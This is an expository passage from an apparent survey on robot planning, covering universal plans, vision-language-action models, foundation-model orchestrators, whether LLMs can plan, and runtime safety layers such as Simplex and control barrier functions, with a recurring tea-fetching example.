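Brooks and his students designed their behaviours by hand. Schoppers (1987), in *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments*, proposed that a planner should generate the robot's responses automatically. Unlike a classical planner, his is given a goal without a particular starting state. It works out in advance what the robot should do in each situation it might meet on the way to that goal. The robot then repeatedly observes and acts, without any search.

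For example, suppose the robot on the tea errand in the previous section can also go back to the kitchen and put the cup down there. The door has two possible states, the robot has two and the cup has three (in the kitchen, in the gripper or on the desk). That makes twelve situations, and seven rules cover them all.

| Situation | Action |
|---|---|
| Cup on desk | Stop |
| Holding cup, robot in study | Put cup on desk |
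| Holding cup, robot in kitchen, door open | Go to study |
| Holding cup, robot in kitchen, door shut | Put cup down in kitchen |
| Cup in kitchen, door shut | Open door |
| Cup in kitchen, door open, robot in kitchen | Take cup |
| Cup in kitchen, door open, robot in study | Go to kitchen |

If someone shuts the door after the robot picks up the cup, the four-step plan from the previous section fails, because the robot cannot turn the handle with a full gripper. A robot following these rules puts the cup down, opens the door, picks the cup up again and carries on.

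### The size objection

The thirty yes-or-no facts in the previous section give about a billion situations, and a phone could store a one-byte response to each. A hundred such facts give about 10³⁰ situations, and no storage device could hold that many responses.

Ginsberg (1989), in *Universal Planning*, argued that a cleverer format does not solve this in general. He imagined the plan as an electronic circuit, with n yes-or-no sensors going in and a yes-or-no signals to the motors coming out. There are (2ᵃ)^(2ⁿ) different universal plans, since each of the 2ⁿ situations can have any of 2ᵃ responses. The number of circuits with g logic gates is at most

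16^g × (g + n)^(2g + a),

because each gate is one of 16 types, and each of the 2g + a connections starts at one of g + n places. To have enough circuits for all the plans, g must grow roughly as fast as 2ⁿ. With a single output signal, the formula gives about 20 million gates for thirty facts, which would fit on a chip, and about 7 × 10²⁷ for a hundred, which would not.

The count shows that most possible plans have no compact form, but useful plans may not be typical of possible plans, and the replies to Ginsberg concentrated on this point. Schoppers (1989), in *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches*, explained that a universal plan stores responses for classes of situations, and uses more memory so that the robot can respond faster. The first rule in the table, for instance, covers four situations. If the model also included thirty irrelevant facts, such as whether it is raining, there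 would be nearly 13 billion situations but still only seven rules.

Schoppers (1994), in *Estimating Reaction Plan Size*, later compared plan size with the number of possible arrangements in the blocks world, a standard toy problem about stacking blocks. N blocks have about N^N arrangements, but his plans grow only as N³. For ten blocks, there are about ten billion arrangements, but the plan size is on the order of a thousand. The plans are smaller because they use variables, which allow one rule about "the block on top of the one you need" to replace a separate rule for every pair of blocks.

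Ginsberg had proposed a test case, stacking nine blocks to spell "fruitcake". Chapman (1989), in *Penguins Can Make Cake*, answered with Blockhead, a program that copies stacks of labelled blocks. It handled 45 blocks, which have about 10⁵⁶ arrangements, with a circuit of 152 gates and a visual system that tracks a few marked points. To dig out a block, Blockhead finds the top of the pile and removes blocks, regardless of which blocks they are, until the one it needs is clear. Chapman added that Ginsberg's argument would also prove vision impossible, since an arbitrary function of a camera's pixels needs an exponentially large circuit too.

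Ginsberg had warned that well-chosen sensors can do a planner's work without appearing to, and Blockhead's visual system read the blocks' positions directly from the simulation. But most of its operations, such as moving a marker up by one block, would be useful for many other tasks, so Chapman seems to have the stronger argument here. However, his success depended on memory. The markers keep their places between steps, so Blockhead can respond differently to identical sensor readings, which a pure universal plan cannot do.

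Jonsson and Bäckström (1996) later proved in *On the Size of Reactive Plans* that universal plans, even with variables, cannot in general be small, fast and certain to reach the goal whenever a solution exists. The proof assumes that the polynomial hierarchy, a large family of complexity classes, does not collapse, an assumption that theorists widely believe is true. Giving up either speed or smallness makes the other two properties easy to achieve. A giant table gives quick answers, and a compact planner that replans before every step needs little memory but may take very long. The proof concerns the hardest cases, so compact plans may still work in the more orderly problems that robots often face.

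Ginsberg did not deny that designers could prepare for the reasonably likely contingencies, but he argued that the robot must then either replan when something unlikely happens or stay limited by what its designers foresaw. In a rejoinder, *Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers* (1989), he distinguished plans that specify an action for every situation from plans that mainly store the results of earlier planning. The networks that Patra and colleagues trained on their planner's choices are of the second kind, and the planner remains available for everything else.

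### How a vision-language-action model produces movement

Trained policies are the modern version of this idea. Like a universal plan, a vision-language-action model (VLA) produces a response to any input, but it learns its responses from examples. One of the best-known VLAs is pi-0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence.

A VLA typically takes in camera images, the positions of the robot's joints and an instruction such as "put the cup on the desk". A network already trained on large amounts of images and text turns the images and words into numerical features. The model uses these features to generate an *action chunk*, a short sequence of movements. Qin and colleagues describe two main ways to generate these movements. Models such as RT-2 and OpenVLA divide movements into discrete units and generate them much as a chatbot generates words. Others, including pi-0.5, produce continuous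 values by gradually refining random numbers.

One common version of this refinement is flow matching. In training, the software takes a recorded chunk A and some random noise ε, and mixes them:

A_τ = τA + (1 − τ)ε, with τ between 0 and 1.

The network receives the mixture, image and instruction, and learns to predict A − ε, the direction from the noise to the recorded movement. When the robot acts, the network starts from pure noise and adjusts it in several small steps in the predicted direction until it has a complete chunk. Flow matching works well for tasks that have several good solutions. If half of the people who recorded the examples steered left around a vase and half steered right, flow matching can produce either detour, whereas a network that learned the average movement would steer the robot into the vase.

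Chunks make movement smoother, but they also make the robot act on old information. A robot that performs 50 movements a second and finishes each 50-movement chunk before using a new image can take up to a second to respond to a cat that jumps onto the desk. By comparison, most of Brooks's robots updated their modules about 25 times a second.

### Why data should replace planning

VLA training combines two main kinds of data. Text, images and video provide general knowledge about objects, their uses and where people keep them. Robot trajectories, which record what a robot sensed and how it moved, connect that knowledge to action. Developers hope that a policy trained on enough kitchens will move sensibly in a new one that nobody has modelled. This relies on similar scenes often calling for similar movements, the same kind of regularity that kept Schoppers's plans small. But his planner grouped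 situations by rules that an engineer could read, while a VLA's groupings are spread over its numerical weights.

The evidence only partly supports this hope. Hu and colleagues report that more varied scenes in the training data can improve a robot's performance, and that pooling data from different robots can help skills transfer between them. Success still depends on whether the data cover the relevant scenes and type of robot. Several of the best-known tests used robots that also appeared in the training or fine-tuning data, so they do not show that a policy can control a robot absent from that data.

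Absolute success rates can also be low. On RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks, Qin and colleagues report average success rates of 6.91% for pi-0.5 and 19.34% for DM0.5, the best trained policy they list. A general-purpose reasoning model did slightly better, at 22.48%. Simulated results may not predict well how these policies perform on real robots, but it is hard to argue from these figures that training has already made planning unnecessary.

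### Where the line blurs

Some trained policies do a little of what planners do. Before it generates movements, pi-0.5 predicts a subtask in words, such as "pick up the cup", and this text guides the movements. This is more like the Procedural Reasoning System choosing a stored procedure than like search, because the model can choose the next subtask without comparing the outcomes of alternatives.

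Other systems clearly do reason at run time. Qin and colleagues describe τ₀-VLA, which keeps a memory of what it has done and sometimes uses a predictive model to search for the best next subtask. World-action models learn to predict future images along with actions. Fast-WAM predicts images only during training, whereas τ₀-WM scores several predicted futures before it acts.

### The cup of tea without a plan

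A layered robot in the style of Allen would stop at the shut door instead of pushing the cup into it. Whether it also avoided putting the tea on the laptop would depend on the behaviour that releases the cup. A gripper that opens as soon as the cup meets resistance from below would leave the tea on the keyboard. One that opens only above a flat, bare patch would avoid the laptop, but a designer would have to think of that condition, as with the planner's precondition in the previous section. The seven-rule universal plan handles the door correctly but still puts the tea on the laptop, because none of its facts describe the surface of the desk.

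A VLA has a better chance with the laptop, because the laptop is in the camera image even if nobody modeled it. If the recordings include many examples of people setting cups down beside computers, the arm will probably move to a free spot. The door could be harder. If the door was already open in every recording, or the robot reached it with an empty gripper, the policy might reach for the handle while still holding the cup, because no example showed it putting the cup down first.

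These robots can all act with a justification, but somebody else has to supply the argument. Allen's designer can point to the module responsible for an action and explain its purpose. A robot following the universal plan puts the cup down at a shut door because it needs an empty gripper to open the door, which the planner established beforehand. The argument for a VLA's movement is that, in its training data, people moved the robot this way in similar scenes and the task succeeded. That can be a good argument, since we don't expect even a skilled driver to derive each turn of the wheel. But its strength depends on how closely the present scene resembles the recorded ones, which is hard to check.

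The argument no longer holds when the robot meets situations outside its training data, and the robot may give no sign that this has happened. Ginsberg raised a version of this problem in 1989, arguing that a robot with an approximate universal plan can recognise where the plan goes wrong only if somebody has labelled those situations in advance. Recordings of successful tasks have no labels for the situations they leave out. A robot using a rule table can at least stop when no entry matches, but flow matching turns noise into a movement for any image, and that movement may look as smooth as a correct one.

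Small errors can also lead a robot into situations unlike those in its training data. If each chunk of actions has a 99% chance of keeping the robot in familiar situations, the chance that it stays in them for 100 chunks in a row is about 37%. Developers can reduce this risk by recording corrections as well as clean demonstrations, so that the policy learns to recover from errors. They can also train it to stop when a scene looks unfamiliar, but this requires examples of unfamiliar scenes, and developers cannot collect all the ones a robot might meet in a home beforehand.

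## The view that a foundation model should do the reasoning

On this view, a robot should reason as it acts by drawing on a foundation model's general knowledge, so that it depends less on what its designers modelled or its trainers demonstrated. No laboratory has recorded a robot setting tea down beside everything that might be lying on a desk, but people have written a great deal about spilled drinks, ruined keyboards and cats getting in the way, and developers train foundation models on that writing.

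Using a foundation model for reasoning addresses the weakest point of explicit planning, its lack of common sense about when to take extra care. The model can recognize that hot tea near a laptop calls for caution, even if nobody wrote a precondition about either.

A foundation model also accepts goals in ordinary language. A STRIPS goal is a list of facts, such as "cup on desk", and a cup standing on a keyboard may well satisfy it. Someone who asks for a cup of tea also expects it to be upright, within reach and away from anything it could ruin, but wouldn't think to list these conditions. A model trained on human writing has a fair chance of inferring them.

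A robot needs more than a foundation model's broad knowledge. Hu and colleagues point out that pretraining doesn't provide information about the current scene or what a particular robot can do. A model may have learned that people keep milk in the fridge, but not whether there is any in this fridge or whether this robot's arm can reach the shelf. The systems below differ mainly in how they supply this missing information.

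### From SayCan to robots that write programs

In 2022, Ahn and colleagues at Google described an early answer, SayCan, in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*. Their robot had a library of several hundred skills, each with a short description such as "pick up the sponge". A language model scored how probable each description was as the next step in carrying out the instruction. A second function, which the team trained by trial and error, estimated from the camera image how likely the skill was to succeed. The robot then ran the skill with the highest value of

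P(description | instruction, steps so far) × P(success | skill, current situation),

added it to the list of steps, and scored the library again, until "done" came out on top.

Suppose the robot is beside the person in the study, the tea is in the kitchen, and the door between the two rooms is shut. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Skill | Fit with the request | Chance of success here | Product |
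|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the cup | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| Go to the kitchen | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| Open the door | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.120 |
| Put the cup on the desk | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.0005 |

The language model alone would choose to pick up a cup that is in another room. Multiplying its score for each action by that action's chance of success makes the robot open the door instead.

The same rule fails if the door then swings shut behind the robot. In the kitchen, picking up the cup might score 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, and opening the door first only 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. The robot picks up the cup and then can't open the door because its gripper is full. Unlike a STRIPS planner, SayCan scores the next skill without predicting the situation that skill will create. A language model could compensate by scoring the door higher, but this one received only the instruction and the steps so far, which showed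 that the robot had opened the door but not that the door had since swung shut.

SayCan still did well for its time. On 101 instructions in a mock-up kitchen, it chose a suitable sequence of skills 84% of the time and completed the task 74% of the time.

It also assumed that each skill had worked. Later in 2022, Huang and colleagues corrected this in *Inner Monologue* by adding feedback to the language model's prompt after every step: whether the skill had succeeded, which objects were in view, and how a person had answered a question. The model could then try again or choose something else.

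In *Code as Policies*, from the same year, Liang and colleagues instead have a language model write a short program that calls functions for perception and movement. For the tea, such a program might locate every object on the desk, find the largest bare patch and place the cup there only if the patch is wide enough. These programs resemble the refinement methods that Patra and colleagues wrote by hand, but the model writes them as needed. Zhou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control*, object that such programs specify only the high-level logic, so engineers still have to build the functions that work out exactly where and at what angle to grasp.

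### How Gemini Robotics 1.5 divides the work

Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) combines these ideas in a current system by splitting the job between two models. The *orchestrator*, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, is a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and produces text. Google optimised it for embodied reasoning (the "ER" in its name), which covers physical problems such as pointing to a place in an image, planning a task and estimating progress. The *action model* is a VLA, which the orchestrator uses as a tool, much like web search, by writing instructions in plain English.

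The team's example is a request to pack a suitcase for a trip to London. With the user's permission, the orchestrator looks up the itinerary and the weather forecast, selects suitable clothes, and writes a plan of instructions, such as packing the rain jacket. The action model receives one instruction at a time and breaks it into segments of a few seconds, such as picking the jacket up from the wardrobe. It can break those segments into single motions, such as moving the gripper left or closing it.

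The action model writes these smaller steps out as text before it moves. This *reasoning trace* becomes part of the model's input, so its next movements depend on the trace as well as the camera image. The team says this helps because it splits a hard translation into two easier ones. Turning "sort the clothes by colour" into short steps draws on what the model learned from language and images, and turning "move the gripper to the left" into motor commands is much simpler to learn. In one run, a humanoid was packing a bag when a water bottle slipped from its right hand and landed near its left. The next line of the trace was to pick the bottle up with the left hand, and the robot did so.

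The orchestrator also has to judge when each step is finished, which the team calls success detection. This is the monitoring function from the first section, and it is difficult. When a robot moved a pack of biscuits from a basket to a spot on a shelf, no single camera showed whether it had succeeded, so the model had to combine several views. A correct judgement can also come too late for a moving robot to use.

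To find out how much the orchestrator matters, the team ran eight long tasks with the same action model and two orchestrators: Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose model of the time. Some tasks required a web search, for instance to find which foods suit someone with a nut allergy, and others required the robot to remember how a desk had looked and restore it.

| Cause of failure | Gemini 2.5 Flash as orchestrator | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 as orchestrator |
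|---|---|---|
| Wrong plan or instruction | 25.5% | 9% |
| Ended a step too early or too late | 6% | 4% |
| Action model could not do the step | 13% | 9% |
| Total | 44.5% | 22% |

Better planning accounts for most of the improvement. The arm also failed less often, perhaps because it received clearer instructions. Even with the better orchestrator, more than half of the failures were errors of planning or judgement rather than of movement. But both orchestrators were foundation models, so the experiment cannot show whether either plans better than a conventional planner with a well-written model.

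### Gemini Robotics 2 and 2.5

Google kept this division of labour in its July 2026 release and improved both parts. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes an action model that controls a humanoid's whole body, whereas earlier versions controlled only the upper body at a table. A robot can now walk to a table, pick up a watering can and carry it to a low shelf. The orchestrator can handle tasks that last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions, and can coordinate robots of different types. A smaller version of the action model runs on the robot and adapts to a new two-armed machine with a few hours of data, typically fewer than 200 examples.

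The new orchestrator, ER 2, processes continuous video and can plan the next step while the current one is still running. According to *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026), developers can declare any control interface as a tool, such as a VLA or a navigation program. In one demonstration, the model uses the ready-made functions of Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, to fetch a snack.

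Hansen and Xu also report how well the model tracks progress. When sorting video frames into five bands of task completion, from 0–20% to 80–100%, it chose the right one 57.4% of the time. It did better at finding the moment when something important happens, such as when to stop pouring, with 91.3% accuracy and an average error of 0.96 seconds. That is good enough for deciding when to start the next step, but stopping the flow is better left to a faster loop, because a robot that pours 50 millilitres of tea a second and stops 0.96 seconds late adds 48 millilitres too much.

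In November, Parada announced version 2.5, a new action model, in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026). According to Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026), Google tested it on more than 200 tasks, and success rates rose by 30% to 100% over earlier models, while execution was 20% to 30% faster. On Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, a humanoid picked loose metal brackets out of bins and placed them in the right containers. The embodied reasoning model tracked the workflow while 2.5 moved the arms and hands, and together they succeeded 96% of the time. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 notes in *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) that Google did not disclose how many attempts the robot made or how long each one took. Sorting brackets on a production line is also much more like the welding arm's work than like work in a stranger's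 kitchen, so the 96% figure is better evidence of dexterity and reliability than of reasoning about the unexpected.

### How a general model controls an arm directly

A more radical option is to drop the action model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can control a robot arm without robot-specific fine-tuning. Zhou and colleagues built a small framework that makes its control loop easy to follow.

The model begins by requesting an observation, which contains camera images and the measured positions of the robot's joints and gripper. It reasons about where the gripper should go next and issues a command. For each arm, the command contains a displacement in metres, a rotation, a gripper opening between 0 and 1, and a limit on how long the movement may run. Ordinary control software computes the target as

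p_goal = p_start + Δp,

where p_start is the gripper's measured position and Δp is the displacement the model asked for. It combines the rotations in a similar way, then moves the arm there in small increments and rejects any step that breaks the limits of the joints. Afterwards, it returns new images and the remaining distance to the target.

Suppose the gripper is 30 centimetres above the table and the cup's handle is 12 centimetres above it. The model commands the arm to lower the gripper by 18 centimetres. The gripper stops at 14 centimetres, the software reports that 2 centimetres remain, and the new image shows the fingers just above the handle. The model then commands the remaining 2 centimetres and closes the gripper. If the cup tips, the next image will show it, and the model can use earlier observations to work out why.

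The control software does not check whether the path is clear or whether the grasp will hold, so the model has to predict both. In simulation, the framework also includes a tool that reports whether the task is actually complete, and the loop continues if it is not. A real kitchen has no such tool, so unless somebody builds a separate check, the robot has to rely on the model's own judgement that the tea has arrived safely.

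Astra's strengths and weaknesses fit the division that Google chose. Hu and colleagues report that it did best on simulated tasks that require understanding meaning, and worst on those that require precise or fast movement. Zhou and colleagues found a similar pattern on real robot arms. Astra completed simple pick-and-place tasks reliably but sometimes chose unsafe grasps, and it succeeded in only 40% of trials overall.

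In other designs, a trained policy produces most of the movements. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) describes a hybrid in which the policy pi-0.5 proposes a sequence of 50 small movements. Astra checks the sequence and either runs up to the first 15 movements or replaces them with a short correction. Astra generated or corrected 14.4% of the movements, and the rest followed pi-0.5. HomeBody, the humanoid that fetched medicine in an unfamiliar kitchen, also pairs Astra with a library of skills.

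### The dispute over whether language models can plan

All of these systems rely on a language model to put steps in a workable order. Subbarao Kambhampati, a planning researcher at Arizona State University, has argued for years that this is a mistake. He and his colleagues set out the objection in 2024, in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*. A language model uses a fixed amount of computation for each word it produces, however hard the problem is, whereas the computation needed to find a plan can grow exponentially. They concluded that the model is probably retrieving something that resembles plans in its training data. They added that people tend to overrate the results because general advice about how to do a task looks like a plan, and readers fill in the missing steps without noticing, which a robot can't do.

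Their main evidence came from PlanBench, a set of planning problems that Valmeekam, Kambhampati and others introduced in 2022. Many of its problems come from the blocks world that Schoppers and Ginsberg argued about. A second version of these blocks world problems, Mystery Blocksworld, replaces the names of the actions and relations with unrelated words but changes nothing else, so a conventional planner solves both versions equally well. GPT-4 solved about a third of the ordinary problems and fewer than 5% of the renamed ones, as one would expect of a system that relies on familiar wording.

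These results are now out of date. In September 2024, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati tested o1-preview, the first of OpenAI's models to write out long reasoning before answering. It solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones, but only about 24% of longer problems, whose plans needed at least 20 steps. When a problem had no solution, it produced an impossible plan in 54% of cases. That last failure matters for a robot, which sometimes has to recognise that it cannot do what somebody asked.

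A year later, in *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp compared three language models with LAMA, a well-established conventional planner, on demanding problems from the International Planning Competition. GPT-5 nearly closed the gap, solving about as many problems as LAMA. Disguising the names used in the problems still lowered the language models' scores, though less than it had for earlier models.

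The blanket claim that language models cannot plan therefore no longer holds. The argument from fixed computation is also weaker for models that reason in writing, because they can write more when a problem is harder. Kambhampati has since argued that such models succeed because they are trained against automatic checkers, which gradually builds the checker's verdicts into the model. He may be right about the mechanism, but whether the plan works will matter more to a robot's owner.

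Two parts of the objection still hold. A language model does not guarantee that its plan is valid, or that no plan exists when it reports that there is none. Its sensitivity to names could also matter in a home, where names usually, but not always, have their ordinary meanings. If the owner keeps screws in the tea tin, the robot has to plan based on the tin's contents rather than its label.

Competition problems also come with a complete list of facts and rules, which a robot never gets. For current models, planning physical movement may be the harder problem. Astra succeeded only 11.1% of the time on tasks that Zhou and colleagues designed to require little understanding of language but careful anticipation of how objects and arms would move.

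### Letting a checker verify the plan

Kambhampati and his colleagues wanted to keep a role for language models in planning. In their *LLM-Modulo* framework, the language model proposes a plan, and separate programs check it and send back a description of any error. This repeats until a plan passes or the system stops. One of the checkers can be *sound*, meaning that it accepts only plans that reach the goal according to its model of the actions.

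The table of actions from the second section can serve as such a checker. Suppose the robot and the cup are in the kitchen, the door is shut, and the language model proposes to take the cup, open the door, go to the study and put the cup on the desk. The checker works through the steps in order. Taking the cup removes "gripper empty" from the list of facts, but opening the door requires that fact, so the checker rejects the plan and reports which condition failed at which step. The language model then moves the door-opening step to the front, and the new plan passes. Checking four steps takes four simple operations, whereas finding a plan can require searching a huge number of combinations.

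The benefit depends on how good the proposals are. If each has an independent probability p of being valid, the chance that at least one of k proposals passes is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each attempt has a 35% chance of success, the chance that at least one of five independent attempts succeeds is 88%, but if each has a 2% chance, fifteen attempts raise the total to only 26%. Real attempts are not independent, since the model gets feedback on what was wrong with the previous one, but the early results followed this pattern. With up to fifteen rounds of feedback, GPT-4's success rate rose to 82% on ordinary blocks problems and 70% on a set of delivery problems, but only to about 10% on Mystery Blocksworld.

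A sound checker is an improvement wherever someone has written a good model, and it takes little computation. But it shows only that the plan works in that model, so it would miss the laptop just as the planner did. One response is to have the language model write the descriptive model too. In *LLM+P*, from 2023, Liu and colleagues had a language model translate a problem from English into a planner's input language and left the search to a conventional planner. People still had to supply the rules of each domain, however, and the planner has no access to any fact the language model leaves out of the translation.

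Combining a language model with a checker works best when the two make different mistakes. The checker reliably catches steps in an impossible order, an error a language model can make in a long plan. The language model may detect an object that is missing from the checker's facts, which the checker cannot do. A designer could require every object the language model detects on the desk to appear in those facts before the robot puts anything down. Most remaining errors would then be failures to see something or describe it correctly.

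### The cup of tea with an orchestrator

Suppose the robot has an orchestrator and an action model like those in the Gemini systems, and starts in the study. It draws on knowledge from different sources at several points.

| Step | Where the knowledge comes from | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Interpret "bring me a cup of tea" | General training on text, plus anything stored about this person | It brings the wrong cup, or tea that has gone cold |
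| Decide to open the door before taking the cup | General training, the camera, and a description of the robot | Nobody told the model that the robot has only one arm |
| Grasp the cup | Robot recordings | The cup is unlike those in the recordings |
| Confirm that the cup is in the gripper | Camera images | The arm hides the cup, and the model ends the step too early |
| Choose a spot on the desk | The camera, and general knowledge about liquids and electronics | The model mistakes a closed grey laptop for part of the desk |
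| Set the cup down | The orchestrator's instruction and robot recordings | The instruction does not mention the laptop |

The robot has a much better chance here than in the earlier versions of the errand, because nobody needs to have written a rule about laptops or recorded a robot avoiding one. If the laptop is visible, the orchestrator can recognise it, infer that the hot tea could damage it, and choose a clear spot to its left. If there is no clear spot, it can ask the person to make room.

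The two models communicate through a sentence (the last row of the table), and the action model can use only that sentence and its own visual input. If an orchestrator reasons correctly about the laptop but then writes "put the cup on the desk", it passes on none of that reasoning. "Put the cup on the bare wood to the left of the laptop" is a much better instruction, though the action model still has to put the cup in the right spot. An engineer investigating an accident therefore has to read the instruction as well as the reasoning that preceded it.

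The justification for the robot's action is now an argument in words, which a person can read and dispute, but which can be fluent and still wrong. If the orchestrator mistakes the laptop for part of the desk, everything it writes afterwards may follow logically from that error, and the same model may well repeat it when it looks again. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), which sets out the orchestrator's intended uses and limits, tells developers not to use the model for safety-critical work. This includes any setting where a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone or damage property, which, read literally, could rule out carrying hot tea past a child.

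## The view that safety belongs in a separate checked layer

If an orchestrator is unfit for safety-critical work, something else has to keep the robot from hurting people. In the fourth view, that job belongs to a small, checkable component that can override the rest of the robot. Engineers call this arrangement *runtime assurance*.

The case for a separate checked layer starts with the limits of testing. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues explain in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) that in commercial aviation, an "extremely improbable" failure is one that happens about once in a billion flight hours. A single robot would take about 114,000 years to run that long. Nobody can test a foundation model to that standard, and developers replace these models so often that test results soon go out of date. A proof about the checked layer lasts longer because it holds whatever the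 rest of the robot commands. Engineers need not repeat it after a model update, and it gets no harder as the robot's reasoning becomes more complex. Hobbs and colleagues add that the layer should increase confidence in a robot, but that engineers still need some confidence in its main controller.

Some systems have always depended on parts that nobody can verify. In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, the computer scientist Lui Sha gives the example of a patient who controls a morphine pump after surgery. The patient may press the button too often, but the pump still has to be safe.

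Sha explains the principle with sorting programs. Suppose engineers have verified a slow program but not a fast one. They let the fast program rearrange a list, but not add, remove or change any item, and they give it a time limit. Checking that the result is in order takes a single pass. If the result is out of order or late, the slow program sorts the list instead. The final list is therefore always correct, even if the fast program has errors.

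### The Simplex architecture

A robot's commands are harder to check than a sorted list, because it is often impossible to tell whether a command is right. Sha therefore requires only that the robot can still recover after carrying it out. His *Simplex architecture* has a complex controller that normally runs the robot, a simple controller that can bring it to safety, and a decision module that switches between them. He cites the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated controller and a second one based on the older 747's. The first should keep the aircraft within conditions the second can handle.

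A robot can be in trouble before it has broken any rule. In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour hasn't hit anything yet, but it can no longer stop in time. The decision module therefore needs a *safe set*, S, which contains only those states from which the simple controller can avoid every forbidden state from then on. If x is the current state, the switching rule is

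u = u_complex if F(x, u_complex) is in S, and u = u_simple otherwise,

where F predicts the state that a command leads to. The guarantee follows step by step. If the robot starts inside S, any command the module accepts keeps it there. If the module rejects a command, the simple controller takes over from a state inside S, and by definition it can keep the robot inside S.

Most of the difficulty is in working out S. Engineers can compute it in advance, which makes the check fast, but for complicated machines they usually have to use a set much smaller than the true one, so the robot stops more often than it needs to. The module can instead simulate the simple controller's manoeuvre before accepting each command. This handles changing surroundings better but takes more computing and depends on an accurate forecast. The problem remains open, and *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe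 Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) still treats describing this recoverable region as the main constraint on switching rules.

The approach has saved lives in aircraft. In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and his F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A system called Auto GCAS detected an imminent collision, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The "complex controller" in this case was a person, but the principle is the same.

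Auto GCAS's designers ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. They chose this order because pilots might turn off a system that interfered with them. One pilot told researchers that a single false alarm would probably be enough. The owner of a home robot might also turn off a safety system that stopped the robot at every chair leg.

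### Braking before the margin runs out

A switch intervenes all at once. *Control barrier functions* can intervene gradually, and Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, set out the theory. Engineers first define a safety margin h, which is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the limit. The robot may then use only commands that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −α(h),

where α is an increasing function that is zero when h is zero. In the simplest version, α(h) = kh. If k is 1 per second, a margin of 2 metres may shrink by at most 2 metres a second, a margin of 10 centimetres by at most 10 centimetres a second, and a margin of zero not at all. A filter checks the main controller's command against this condition and, if the command fails, replaces it with the nearest one that passes.

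Suppose the tea robot drives towards a wall at 1.5 m/s and can brake at 2 m/s². It needs v²/2b = 1.5²/(2 × 2), or 0.56 metres, to stop. If it also takes 0.2 seconds to react, it travels another 0.30 metres first, for a total of 0.86. With D as the distance to the wall, T as the reaction time and b as the braking rate, the margin is

h = D − vT − v²/2b.

When the robot accelerates at u, the distance shrinks at v and the stopping distance grows at u(T + v/b). The condition on the margin therefore becomes

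u ≤ (kh − v) / (T + v/b).

The table gives the result for a robot still moving at 1.5 m/s, with k at 1 per second.

| Distance to wall | Margin | What the filter allows |
|---|---|---|
| 3.00 m | 2.14 m | Speeding up by at most 0.67 m/s² |
| 2.36 m | 1.50 m | Constant speed at most |
| 2.00 m | 1.14 m | Braking at 0.38 m/s² or harder |
| 1.00 m | 0.14 m | Braking at 1.43 m/s² or harder |
| 0.86 m | 0 | Braking at 1.58 m/s² or harder |

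In practice the robot would start to slow down at 2.36 metres and would never reach the lower rows at full speed. A Simplex switch could let it carry on at 1.5 m/s until 0.86 metres and then brake as hard as possible. Braking that hard, at 2 m/s², raises the tea by about 8 millimetres at the front of a cup 8 centimetres wide, even without sloshing, while braking at 0.38 m/s² raises it by less than 2 millimetres. An emergency stop that prevents a collision can therefore scald someone, unless the designers include spilling among the harms to avoid.

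The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the numbers used to calculate it. If the floor is wet and the robot can brake at only 1 m/s², a robot that waits until it is 0.86 metres from the wall hits it at about 1.1 m/s. Engineers can allow for this by assuming the worst floor they expect, but the robot then drives more slowly on every other floor.

Flight tests give a sense of how much modelling errors matter. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system based on barrier functions that was fitted to a modified F-16. The system blends the pilot's command with a safe manoeuvre, and gives the manoeuvre more weight as the aircraft nears a limit. In September 2024, pilots deliberately tried to break limits on altitude, airspace and acceleration, and the system passed all 14 test points. But the measured acceleration overshot its limit by fractions of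 a g, because the designers had used a simplified model of how the aircraft responds to commands. The aircraft also bobbed up and down near the altitude limits when the pilot kept pushing against them.

These results are impressive, although the system supervised a human pilot rather than an AI, and open sky contains far fewer surprises than a kitchen. Engineers also disagree about which method is best. Hobbs and colleagues say that barrier-based filters intervene more smoothly than switching does, whereas *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* lists rapid back-and-forth corrections among the filters' drawbacks. It also notes that blended control is hard to certify, and favours Simplex for robots with limited computing power.

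### Proving what the robot will choose

Runtime assurance leaves the main controller unverified. Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and their colleagues instead separate out the part that makes high-level decisions and prove things about that part. Their method, set out in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013), uses a belief-desire-intention agent, whose beliefs, goals and rules engineers can list. The property they want to prove is

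□ B ¬bad,

where □ means "always" and B means "the agent believes". In other words, the agent never deliberately makes a choice that it believes to be unsafe.

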